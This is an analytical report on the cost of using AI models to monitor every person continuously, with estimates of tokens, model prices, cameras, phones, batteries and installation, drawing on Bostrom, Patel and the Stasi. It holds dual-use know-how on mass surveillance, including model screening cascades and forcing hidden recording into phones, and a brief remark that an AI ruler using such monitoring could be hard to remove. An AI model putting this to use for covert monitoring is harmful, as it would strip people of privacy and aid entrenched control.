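# The cost of continuously monitoring every living person: sensors, data, computing and electricity

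## What continuous monitoring of everyone means

Continuous monitoring of every living person would mean recording what each of the world's eight billion people says and does, at all hours, and interpreting the recordings soon enough for someone to act on them. No government does this, but many already collect more sound, video and location data than their staff can examine. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, by the journalist Ball (2026), points out that London has cameras everywhere and nobody watching what they record. The US National Security Agency once gathered more data than it could analyse in real time. AI models that transcribe speech and describe images can now do some of this work. The cost of using them to monitor everyone would depend on the sensors, data, computing and electricity required.

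The question matters because the need for labour has always limited surveillance. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about a tracking device on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) builds on that remark: following anyone for weeks took a team of agents, so police rarely did it. A ruler who used machines to watch people would escape this limit and depend on fewer subordinates who might refuse an order. Such a ruler, human or AI, might be very hard to remove, because opponents have to talk to one another before they can act together, and the monitoring could reveal those conversations.

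The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that if an invention let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with materials anyone can get, civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to survive. He has published a cost estimate for monitoring people with a tag, a worn device that records the sound and images around its wearer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has published one for monitoring them with cameras.

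### Four choices

The cost depends on whom the system covers, how much detail it records, how quickly a model interprets the recordings and how long the operator keeps them. We can see what each choice adds by considering a hospital pharmacist's ordinary day. She has breakfast with her son, rides a bus, dispenses medicines for eight hours, hands a small packet to a colleague in a corridor, buys food on the way home, phones her sister and goes to bed at eleven.

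Coverage determines which of these moments are recorded. A police force that follows only suspects has no recording of her, or only the phone call if her sister is a suspect. Street cameras add the bus stop and perhaps the door of the shop. Covering everyone everywhere adds the son, and nearly all the extra hours are indoors, at the breakfast table, in the corridor and in the bedroom.

Monitoring also varies in how much detail it records. Location data alone would reduce her day to five or six addresses and times. Speech would add what she told her sister, and images would add the packet, which nobody mentioned aloud. The interval between images also matters. If the handover lasts four seconds, a camera that takes one image every ten seconds has a 40 percent chance of recording it, while a camera that takes one every second records it about four times.

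How quickly a system analyzes recordings affects what they can be used for. An investigator tracing the packet can wait until the next morning for an answer, but stopping the colleague at the hospital door requires one within seconds. The number of images is the same either way, but a system that must answer within seconds needs enough computers for its busiest minute because it can't spread the work evenly over day and night. This affects speech more than images, because people talk in bursts, while a camera on a fixed schedule produces as many images at midnight as at noon.

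Suppose nothing about a woman's day looked suspicious. If the operator deletes the recording after 24 hours, little or nothing of that day remains, but if the operator keeps it for ten years, a later government can search it for a remark that was harmless when she made it, or for every meeting with a sister who has since joined the opposition. Keeping recordings longer requires more storage, and each new search through them can require more computing.

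### Three levels and their token rates

This report uses three levels of detail as benchmarks for the cost of monitoring. Each covers eight billion people around the clock, with interpretation in real time. At the lightest level, *listening*, software transcribes all speech and a model processes the text. *Sampled watching* takes one image per person every ten seconds, and *continuous watching* takes one every second. The levels don't specify how long the data is kept, because that affects the cost of storage but not the cost of interpreting the data for the first time.

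The workload is measured in tokens, the units in which a model takes in text, sound or images. A short English word is usually one token and a long one may be several, so a common rule of thumb is an average of 1.3 tokens per word. Training produces a model, and inference is running the trained model on new tokens.

Estimating how much speech a monitoring system would hear requires knowing how many words a person says in a day. In *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?*, Mehl, Vazire and colleagues (2007) had 396 university students in the United States and Mexico wear a recorder for several days. In the standard set-up, it recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, about 4 percent of the time, and the wearers could not tell when it was on. The researchers counted the words in the transcripts and scaled the counts up to a 17-hour waking day. Women and men both averaged about 16,000 words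 a day.

A much larger replication, *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025), pooled recordings from 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in four countries and found lower averages of 11,950 words a day for men and 13,349 for women. Individuals ranged from under 100 to over 120,000. Mehl, who worked on both studies, told Rajalakshmi (2026) in *Are we talking less?* that the overall average was about 12,700 and that the daily count fell steadily between 2005 and 2019, by 338 words each year. The samples all came from Western societies, so any figure for the whole world is an extrapolation.

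At 1.3 tokens per word, 12,700 words make about 16,500 tokens and 16,000 words make 20,800. A round figure of 20,000 tokens per person per day is therefore somewhat generous, leaving some room for speaker names, times and languages that need more tokens per word than English. This figure includes only each person's own speech, counted once. A system that transcribed everything audible around each person would process a conversation between two people twice and would also transcribe the television.

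The token rate for images is based on an assumed 1,000 tokens per image. The actual number ranges from a few hundred to a few thousand, depending on the model and the resolution. At 1,000 tokens per image, one image every ten seconds is 100 tokens a second, or 8,640 images and 8.64 million tokens a day. One image every second takes ten times as many tokens.

| Level | Tokens per second, per person | Tokens per day, per person | Tokens per day, 8 billion people |
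|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 0.23 (average) | 20,000 | 160 trillion |
| Sampled watching | 100 | 8.64 million | 69 quadrillion |
| Continuous watching | 1,000 | 86.4 million | 691 quadrillion |

Sampled watching takes 432 times as many tokens as listening, and continuous watching takes 4,320 times as many. Adding speech to either kind of watching hardly changes the total. For sampled watching, it adds 20,000 tokens to 8.64 million, an increase of about 0.2 percent. Switching the cameras off for seven hours of sleep would have a much larger effect, saving 29 percent.

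Converting tokens into hardware and power takes a few more units. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP per second measures a computer's speed. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, performs at most about a thousand trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format common in AI. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. A watt-hour is a unit of electrical energy; a ten-watt lamp uses one in six minutes. A steady draw of one watt for each of eight billion people adds up to 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, or 125 gigabytes for each of eight billion people, about what a basic smartphone holds.

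### What human watchers can manage

A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays or sick leave. Watching eight billion people would take 33.6 billion watchers, about four times the world's population. Even if one person in ten worked as a watcher, each watcher on duty would have to follow 42 people at once.

East Germany came closer to continuously monitoring everyone than most states have. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the BStU, the office that took charge of its files. The informer figure is an estimate, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the accepted number until 2008 was 174,000. With a population of 16.4 million, East Germany had one Stasi employee for every 180 citizens, which Jedlitschka (2012),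 in *The Lives of Others*, compares with one for every 595 at the Soviet KGB. Including informers, the Stasi's ratio was one for every 59.

Even the Stasi came nowhere near continuous monitoring. If all 91,000 employees had done nothing but watch people in shifts, each one on duty would have had about 760 people to follow. Most of them had other work. The official handbook on the ministry, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, describes a staff that ranged from the kitchen help to the minister. The informers worked on particular targets. The Stasi's coverage was wide, but its detail was very uneven. Its central card file had entries on six million people, about a million of them West Germans, but Jedlitschka describes individual files that ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

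Listening was especially slow work. The Stasi's telephone-tapping units employed about a thousand people at the end of 1989, according to *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, Schmole's history of the department. In the 1960s, listeners sat with headphones, wrote by hand and rewound the tapes repeatedly to separate useful remarks from family chatter. On one day in October 1978, a single section tapped 14 lines between West and East Berlin and recorded 783 calls, which yielded 33 items of operational interest and 92 reports on people's moods and opinions. Tape was scarce, so the Stasi soon erased its recordings, and what survives is mostly transcripts in the files of the people it targeted.

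None of this saved the East German government, which fell to mass protests in the autumn of 1989. Its fall is some evidence against the idea that well-informed rulers are secure, but a regime that relied on 91,000 human employees is only partly comparable to one that relied on machines.

Bankston and Soltani estimated what it costs federal agents in the United States to follow a suspect's car without the driver noticing, at $50 an hour for each agent. Covert pursuit takes five cars with one agent in each, so that one car is in place whichever way the suspect turns. The agents cost $250 an hour and the cars another $25. A GPS tracker costs $200 to install and remove, for four agent-hours of work, plus $40 a month for service. No agent has to follow the car, and the average hourly cost falls the longer the tracker stays on. The phone figures are what three American carriers charged police for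 location data in 2009.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| One car, two agents | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| Covert pursuit on foot, five agents | $250.00 | $250.00 |
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| Radio beeper with a car behind it | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| Fake phone mast carried in a car | $105.00 | $105.00 |
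| GPS tracker | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

Over 28 days, the five cars cost $184,800, 770 times as much as the GPS tracker, which cost $240. Costs fall this sharply only when agents no longer have to follow the target. The radio beeper, an older device, saved much less because two agents still had to drive behind it.

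At the same rate of $275 an hour, covertly following one person for a year costs $2.4 million. Following all eight billion people would cost about $19 quadrillion a year, more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output. Tracking everyone at Sprint's charge of $30 a month would cost $2.9 trillion a year, a sum governments could at least discuss, but it would provide only their locations over time.

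Bankston and Soltani priced the collection of location data, but excluded equipment and the later work of reviewing what the police collected. Leaving out review is tolerable for location data, but with sound and images, review is most of the labour, and AI has made it cheap. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (March 2025), Stanley estimated that analysing video with Google's Gemini model cost roughly 10 cents an hour, or $2.40 for a full day, but warned that such models still struggled to count objects and sometimes described things that were not there. That price excludes the camera, the connection and the staff who review the alerts.

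## Two published estimates and the argument they rest on

At Stanley's rate of $2.40 a day, having a model interpret video of one person around the clock would cost $876 a year, and doing the same for eight billion people would cost $7 trillion a year. Bostrom and Patel have both published much smaller figures. Bostrom's is a price at which he thinks the world could afford to monitor everyone, while Patel's is an estimate of the cost of interpreting footage from the cameras that one country already has.

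### Bostrom's tag and the $140 threshold

In the "High-tech Panopticon" passage of his 2019 paper, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most rooms and vehicles.

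The tag has to cover everyone because even a very small number of people could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that if there were an easy way to destroy a city, more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. A system that missed a random 1 percent of the population would leave about 80 of them unwatched. A cheaper system that covered only suspects, or only cities, would not solve this problem.

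Bostrom says very little about the cost. He expects cheaper cameras, data transmission, storage and computing, together with better AI, to make the system affordable, perhaps soon. As an example, he says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the world's annual output. A real design would have to meet that threshold. He doesn't claim that the system costs $140 or predict when it will, and he doesn't divide the sum among the tag, the connection, the computers and the officers.

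For eight billion people, $140 each comes to $1.12 trillion a year. Whether that is under 1 percent of world GDP depends on the measure of GDP, which Bostrom does not specify in his example. Each country's output can be converted into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which adjusts for local prices and so raises the figure for poorer countries, where a dollar buys more. The table uses both measures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The last column shows the cost per person that would equal 1 percent of GDP.

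| Year and measure | World GDP | Share taken by $1.12 trillion | 1 percent of GDP, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market rates | $88.5 trillion | 1.27% | $111 |
| 2019, PPP | $140.6 trillion | 0.80% | $176 |
| 2026, market rates (projected) | $126.3 trillion | 0.89% | $158 |
| 2026, PPP (projected) | $222.8 trillion | 0.50% | $278 |

When Bostrom published the paper, his claim was true at PPP but not at market rates. Even with the actual 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the share at market rates was 1.2 percent. For eight billion people, the share first fell below 1 percent in 2025. The 2026 figures date from April but remain a fair guide, because the IMF's October forecast for growth this year was 3.1 percent, the same as in April (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

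Market exchange rates are a better measure than PPP for most of this system, because chips and cameras sell for similar dollar prices everywhere, including in poor countries where other prices are low. PPP makes more sense for the wages of local staff.

Inflation accounts for much of the improvement since 2019. World output rose 43 percent in dollars, but the IMF's growth rates imply that its volume rose only about 19 percent. Adjusting the $140 for this inflation gives about $168, or 1.06 percent of GDP in 2026, so in 2019 dollars the claim still narrowly fails at market rates. The difference matters little to Bostrom's argument, since 1.06 percent is hardly less affordable than 0.89 percent.

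The cost would be a greater burden in poor countries, since $140 a person is 14 percent of GDP where GDP is $1,000 a person. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the means to prevent it. Richer countries would therefore presumably have to pay for monitoring in the poorest ones.

A budget of $140 a year, or 38 cents a day, would have to cover the tag and its replacements, a connection that carries video all day, storage, computers, the officers and the police they send out. It might also have to cover sensors in every room and vehicle where people may take off their tags. Bostrom suggests that governments could build such a system in advance and leave most of its powers unused until a danger appeared. That would save electricity and staff time, but governments would still have to buy the tags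 and most of the computers beforehand.

Bostrom also argues that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The savings and other benefits would have to exceed $1.12 trillion a year for this to be true, but he doesn't add them up.

Bostrom also does not recommend building the system. He warns that better means of social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion, and writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges this but argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 percent of humanity or cuts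 world output by more than half for over a decade. The essay points out that states caused the events that have come closest to this standard, such as the Mongol conquests. A state that needed total control might kill many of the people who resisted it, and the $140 estimate does not account for such deaths.

### Patel's estimate for American cameras

Patel made his estimate during a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he argues that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal in the United States, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect data that people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. He calculates the cost of having a model look at the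 footage from every surveillance camera in the country to show that AI removes the practical obstacle, a lack of staff.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images per camera per year | 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 | 3,153,600 |
| Tokens per camera per year | × 1,000 tokens per image | 3.15 billion |
| Cost per camera per year | × $0.10 per million tokens | $315 |
| Cost for all cameras per year | × 100 million cameras | $31.5 billion |

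Patel rounds this to about $30 billion, and expects it to fall tenfold every year.

He gives no source for the 100 million cameras, but the number is reasonable. The research firm IHS Markit put the total at 70 million in 2018, or one camera for every 4.6 people, according to CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China*. Employees of OpenAI and Google used a similar figure in a court brief supporting Anthropic, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *i want the deal that the us government got*. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts that the number of surveillance cameras worldwide will grow by 6 percent a year between 2022 and 2030. At that rate, the 70 million American cameras of 2018 would now number about 112 million. ABI Research also expects 148 million cameras in all of North America by 2030, which at the same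 growth rate implies about 117 million today. Patel's conclusion would hold with a count of 70 million, which would reduce his total to $22 billion, or 117 million, which would raise it to $37 billion.

The location of the cameras is a bigger problem. Patel's calculation covers only places that already have a camera, although he writes that by 2030 the government might be able to follow events in "every single nook and cranny" of the country for less than it costs to remodel the White House. CBS News reported that American cameras were most common in private businesses such as shops, hotels, restaurants and offices. The hospital pharmacist who hands a colleague a packet would probably be on camera in the shop, at the bus stop and perhaps in the corridor, but nobody would see her at breakfast or hear her phone call.

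The government would also have to buy, request or demand the footage from a very large number of owners, and then pay to transmit it. Patel's $30 billion covers only the cost of feeding images into a model. It doesn't include obtaining, transmitting or storing the footage. It also leaves out sound, the work of recognising the same person on different cameras, and anyone to respond to what the model finds.

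### Extending the calculation to eight billion people

Patel's settings exactly match those of sampled watching, so we can extend his calculation to the world by replacing each camera with a person. The cost is $315 a person and $2.5 trillion in total, or 2 percent of world GDP in 2026 at market exchange rates.

Interpreting the footage from the world's existing cameras would be much cheaper. ABI Research counted 765 million surveillance cameras in 2022, and at its forecast growth rate there would be about 960 million now. At $315 per camera, interpreting their footage would cost about $300 billion a year, an eighth of the cost of watching every person. Patel's total for the United States is low for the same reason, since it covers only cameras and there are fewer cameras than people.

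At $315 a person, interpretation alone would cost more than twice the $140 Bostrom allows for the entire system. To reach $140, the price would have to fall from 10 cents to 4.4 cents per million tokens, or the interval between images would have to grow to about 23 seconds, and even then nothing would be left for tags, connections or staff.

Bostrom's tag would probably need more than one image every ten seconds, since software could hardly follow someone's hands at that rate. At Patel's price, one image a second would cost $3,154 a person each year, more than 22 times Bostrom's threshold. The total for everyone would be $25 trillion, a fifth of world GDP.

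Monitoring speech is far cheaper. It takes 7.3 million tokens per person per year, which cost 73 cents at the same price per token. Having a model read the transcripts for the whole world would cost $5.8 billion a year, not including the cost of making them.

### How the choice of model changes the total

Patel assumes the operator uses an open model, one that anyone can download and run. Some commercial models now cost the same. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 at 10 cents per million input tokens, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

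The most capable models cost far more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, 20 percent less than for the previous version (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10. OpenAI's mid-priced model, GPT-6 Sol, costs $2. The table applies the four prices to eight billion people for a year, assuming that every model accepts images and uses 1,000 tokens per image.

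| Model | Price per million input tokens | Listening | Sampled watching | Continuous watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $5.8 billion | $2.5 trillion | $25 trillion |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $117 billion | $50 trillion | $505 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $467 billion | $202 trillion | $2,018 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $584 billion | $252 trillion | $2,523 trillion |

Sampled watching with Fable 5.2 would cost $25,229 a person, or 1.6 times world GDP in total. With Luna it would cost 2 percent of GDP. The people, the images and the number of tokens are the same in both cases, so the eighty-fold difference comes entirely from the price of the model. The cost of listening would stay well under Bostrom's threshold even with Fable 5.2. Having that model read everything that everyone says would cost $58 a person, or 0.37 percent of world GDP.

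The model the operator needs depends on the task. Patel predicts that by 2028 there will be an open model "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". Its notes might record that a pharmacist gave a colleague a small packet, but deciding whether the packet held stolen medicine or a sandwich is harder. For that, the model might need data on what is missing from the stockroom, who was on duty and what the two had said to each other earlier. It might also need to be more capable.

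The operator could combine models in a screening cascade, in which a cheap model checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a more expensive model or a person. If Luna passed one image in a hundred to Fable 5.2, this would add $252 per person per year to the $315, while one in a thousand would add $25. But the better model receives only the images that the cheaper one flags as doubtful, so if Luna mistook the packet for somebody's lunch, Fable 5.2 would never examine it.

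All these totals, like Patel's, leave out the cost of the model's output. For each of the four models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A 40-word note is about 50 tokens, so writing one for every image would add a quarter to the total. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each image, the total would be six times as high, and sampled watching with Luna would cost $15 trillion a year.

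Models can use far more tokens than that. When Willison asked Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the model, at its highest reasoning setting, used 128,000 tokens and produced no picture. At $40 per million output tokens, the attempt would have cost about $5, while reading one image costs less than a cent.

The instructions telling a model what to look for would add less to the cost, because companies give large discounts on text a model has already processed. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for such text instead of $8.

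List prices are also an uncertain guide for a project of this size. They include the seller's profit, and a government might pay less by running an open model on its own chips. But they apply to customers who each use a small share of the world's computing. Sampled watching requires 69 quadrillion tokens a day, which might be more than anyone could supply at any price.

### The affordability argument in six premises

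Neither Bostrom nor Patel sets out the argument step by step, but a full version of it needs six premises:

1. Sensors can cover everyone, wherever they are.
2. Networks can carry the recordings to data centres, or cameras and phones can process them on the spot.
3. Cheap models can interpret the recordings well enough.
4. The world has enough chips and electricity to run these models, or soon will.
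5. Prices will keep falling.
6. Someone can act on what the models find.

If all six are true, continuous monitoring of everyone is affordable or soon will be.

Patel treats the sensors as already in place, as did the employees in their court brief, which states that "the devices and data streams required to do this already exist". That is reasonable for monitoring people in public places and online, but not for watching everyone at home. Bostrom instead gives everyone a new device, which adds the cost of eight billion devices.

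Neither author checks whether there are enough chips and electricity. Patel uses a market price, which is what a customer pays for an additional million tokens today. That price doesn't show whether the world could supply enough computing for 25 quintillion tokens in a year. If the world couldn't, even a government with an unlimited budget would have to wait for new factories and power stations.

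The premise about cheap models affects several of the others. Sampled watching costs 2 percent of world GDP if Luna is good enough, but more than 100 percent if only a model like Fable 5.2 will do. In that case, the operator would probably also need many more chips and much more electricity, and prices would have to fall about 180-fold before interpretation alone fitted within Bostrom's $140.

Falling prices can make up for a high cost today, but only for the part of the system whose price is falling. If Luna's price dropped tenfold, to one cent per million tokens, sampled watching would cost $32 a person, leaving $108 of Bostrom's $140 for everything else. A further tenfold drop would save only another $28. By then the tags, connections and staff would make up most of the cost, and cameras would still have to be installed in rooms that lack them.

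How much an operator needs the ability to act depends on its purpose. Bostrom's system has to stop an attack before it happens, so it needs officers and police who can respond within minutes. A ruler who wants to identify members of the opposition can wait until the next day, and may need to arrest only a few of them to frighten the rest.

The argument can also hold for a single country even if it fails for the whole world. At Patel's settings and price, interpreting images of all 340 million Americans would cost about $107 billion a year. Reading transcripts of everything they say would cost about $250 million with Luna, or $20 billion with Fable 5.2.

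## Cameras and microphones: what exists and what is missing

The world already has more cameras than people. Most are in phones, and most of those phones spend the day in pockets and bags or on tables. To test the premise that sensors can cover everyone, we need to know how many sensors exist, where they are, what powers them and who can access the recordings.

### Surveillance cameras

Analysts estimate the number of surveillance cameras in the world from sales, since nobody has counted them. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019), for example, draws on annual shipment figures going back to 2004. Analysts must also assume how long cameras last. If sales are steady, assuming seven years instead of five raises the estimate by 40 percent.

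The figure of about 960 million cameras today comes from applying ABI Research's forecast growth to its estimate of 765 million in 2022. Estimates for China vary widely. Optics Mag repeats a popular claim that the world has 770 million cameras and that more than half are in China, which means at least 385 million. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* puts the Chinese number at over 600 million but gives no source. The gap between these estimates is larger than the number of cameras in the United States. ABI Research's *Video Surveillance Camera Installed Base* (2023) places "the vast majority" of the world's cameras in China, which fits the higher figure better.

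The world total may also have grown more slowly than ABI Research forecast. According to Security World Market, the research firm Novaira found that China's video surveillance market shrank by 4 percent in 2025, its fourth annual decline, and that upgrades and replacements were increasingly taking the place of new installations. If half of the 765 million cameras were in China and China's total had not grown since 2022, the world would now have about 865 million.

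| Area | Cameras | People per camera |
|---|---|---|
| China | 600 million | 2.3 |
| United States | 112 million | 3 |
| Rest of the world | 250 million | 25 |
| World | 960 million | 8.3 |

The figure for the rest of the world is the least reliable because it is calculated by subtracting the others from the global total. If China has 385 million cameras, the rest of the world would have one for every 14 people. Either way, most countries are much further from full coverage than China and the United States.

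Many of the cameras are also hard to access remotely. When IPVM's *IHS Reports 245 Million Security Cameras Are Installed Worldwide* described an earlier estimate, only about 20 percent of cameras were network cameras, which can send video over the internet without extra equipment. The share is probably much higher now. Shops had 20 percent of US cameras in 2025, more than any other sector, according to ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*. That would be about 22 million cameras, each of which sees a given customer for a few minutes a week.

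### Phones in use and parts made each year

Phones are far more common. There are 7.74 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2026, almost one per person (Baburajan, 2026, *Ericsson Mobility Report*). But many people have more than one subscription. Ericsson (2026), a Swedish maker of network equipment, adds that phone companies take time to delete inactive subscriptions, and that several people share a subscription in some developing regions.

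The GSMA, the industry body for mobile operators, estimates the number of people rather than subscriptions. It found that 56 percent of the world's population owned a smartphone in 2024, but only 24 percent of Africa's, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. iefimerida's *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες του ίντερνετ στο κινητό παγκοσμίως* (2026) reported that 4.8 billion people were using mobile internet on their own device by 2025. That is 60 percent of eight billion, and about 3 billion fewer than the number of subscriptions.

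Factories make enough parts to give everyone a camera and a microphone fairly quickly. Manufacturers shipped 7 billion compact camera modules, which each contain a sensor and a lens, in 2024, according to Yole Group's *Camera modules reimagined* (2025). About 6.7 billion went into phones and other consumer products, and more than 250 million into vehicles. Phones alone used 4.4 billion image sensors, an average of 3.7 each, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone CIS Shipments Climb 2% YoY in 2024* (2025).

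Yole Group's *Microphones, Microspeakers and Audio Processing 2025* (2025) reports that Infineon, the largest maker of the chips inside microphones, shipped 2.6 billion of them, or 38 percent of the market. That implies a total of 6.8 billion chips.

One camera and one microphone for each of eight billion people would take about 14 months of the world's output of each. Bostrom's tag needs several of each. With three cameras and two microphones per tag, the first set for everyone would use 3.4 years of camera production and 2.4 years of microphone production. If a tag lasted three years, replacements would take 8 billion cameras a year, 14 percent more than the world made in 2024. Yole Group expects annual camera output to pass 8.6 billion by 2030, but the replacements would leave very few of those for phones and cars.

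A tag also needs a processor, a radio and memory, and memory is scarce because AI data centres are buying so much of it. These data centres add computing power that can interpret recordings, but for now their demand for memory makes recording devices more expensive. Memory makes up 54 percent of the cost of parts in a cheap phone, up from 20 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The research firm IDC expects the shortage to reduce phone shipments to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, according to Baburajan (2026), in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*. Yole Group warns that image sensors could be affected too, as Knoll (2026) reports in *Sony Extends its Leading Position as China Overtakes South Korea*. IDC expects little relief before the second half of 2028.

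### From a sensor to a usable recording

A sensor is useful to the operator of a monitoring system only if it is on, connected, pointed at something worth recording and accessible to the operator. Few existing sensors meet all four conditions.

The 4.8 billion people with their own devices carry about 18 billion cameras, an average of 3.7 per phone. When a phone is in a pocket, all its lenses face cloth. When it lies on a table, the lenses on one side film the ceiling and those on the other film the tabletop. The microphone works in both places, although cloth muffles the sound.

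Phones are easier to connect and access. Their owners charge them, usually every day, and pay for the connection. A few companies also control most of the software. IDC expects 69 percent of phones shipped in 2027 to run Android, 26 percent Apple's iOS and 5 percent Huawei's HarmonyOS NEXT. A government that could force these companies to add a hidden recording function might reach most phones with a software update. It would also have to force some phone makers, since many modify Android.

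Surveillance cameras are usually on, and somebody has pointed them at a door, a till or a street. But they belong to millions of owners, who use many different recorders and may not keep them online.

Smart speakers are the closest thing to a ready-made network of home microphones. They run on mains power, stay connected and listen for a word that activates them. Manufacturers shipped 148 million smart speakers and displays in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Q4 2024 Smart Speaker Results*. Five years at that rate would put 740 million in homes. But the world has about 2 billion households, and many of those with a smart speaker have several.

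Microphones also pick up people who don't own one. If 60 percent of people carried a phone and owners were spread evenly, phones could pick up 84 percent of two-person conversations, because the chance that neither person had one would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. At Africa's ownership rate of 24 percent, they could pick up 42 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because people without phones tend to live near one another. Cameras capture fewer people who don't own one, because a person's tag records others only when they are in view.

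### Why a small battery can't film all day

A lithium-ion battery stores roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram. A tag that is comfortable to wear around the neck might have room for 20 grams of battery, which would hold 5 watt-hours, about a quarter as much as a phone.

Filming takes power for the image sensor, the chip that compresses the video and the radio that sends it. Suppose these draw 1.2 watts together, and recording and sending sound takes another 0.05 watts. The battery would last four hours. A battery that lasted 24 hours would need to hold 30 watt-hours and would weigh 120 grams, not counting the tag around it.

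Taking still images saves energy if the camera, chip and radio can sleep between images. The table assumes each image keeps these parts awake for half a second. All the levels include sound.

| What the tag records | Average power | Life of a 5-watt-hour battery | Battery weight for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.05 watts | 100 hours | 5 grams |
| Sampled watching, one image every ten seconds | 0.11 watts | 45 hours | 11 grams |
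| Continuous watching, one image every second | 0.65 watts | 8 hours | 62 grams |
| Full video | 1.25 watts | 4 hours | 120 grams |

On these assumptions, a small tag can support sampled watching but not continuous watching. The result for sampled watching may be too optimistic, because a mobile radio can stay on for several seconds after it sends something, so a tag that sent an image every ten seconds might keep its radio on almost all the time. The tag could save the images and send them once a minute, but then an officer might see a weapon up to a minute late. Adding cameras that point in other directions would shorten the battery life further.

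Existing products have the same problem. Police body cameras cost several hundred dollars and weigh far more than a pendant. They typically have to last one shift of about 12 hours before recharging, and most don't record the whole shift. Popular smart glasses with a camera cost roughly $300 to $400 and weigh about 50 grams. Their batteries hold less than one watt-hour, so they would run out in under 48 minutes at 1.25 watts. Ericsson reports that manufacturers shipped about 10 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025 and lists all-day battery life among the improvements that glasses with displays still need.

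Frequent charging also wears batteries out. A typical cell loses about a fifth of its capacity after 500 full charges. With sampled watching, the 5-watt-hour battery would use about half a charge a day and reach that point after 2.6 years. With continuous watching, it would need three charges a day and reach it in just over five months.

People also have to take the tag off to charge it, unless they wear it while it is plugged in. At night it could record the room from a charger beside the bed. To cover charging during the day, the operator would need a spare tag for each person, a battery that people can swap, or a sensor in the room.

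### Three designs for eight billion people

The operator could put cameras wherever people go, use their phones as microphones, or give everyone a tag. The cost estimates below use rough prices and cover only the devices and their installation.

Most of the fixed cameras would be in homes. At four people per household, the world has 2 billion homes. If each has four rooms, counting the kitchen and bathroom, one camera per room would require 8 billion cameras. Workplaces, schools, shops, stairwells and vehicles might need another 3 billion. One camera every 50 metres along 50 million kilometres of road adds 1 billion, for a total of 12 billion.

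A cheap indoor camera costs about $30. With another $30 for installation, the 11 billion indoor cameras would cost $660 billion. Outdoor cameras also need a weatherproof case, a pole and a power supply. At $500 each, the 1 billion street cameras would cost $500 billion. If every camera lasted five years, the cost would average $232 billion a year, or $29 per person. One camera per room would still leave blind spots, and none of these cameras would cover fields or forests.

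At current output, manufacturers would need about 48 years to make twelve billion cameras. This assumes they make about 250 million a year, enough for owners to replace a fifth of today's 960 million surveillance cameras and add 6 percent. Replacing a fifth of the twelve billion each year would take 2.4 billion cameras, almost ten times current output. A worker who installed ten cameras a day could install about 2,300 a year, so installing 2.4 billion a year would take about a million workers, all of whom would need access to people's homes.

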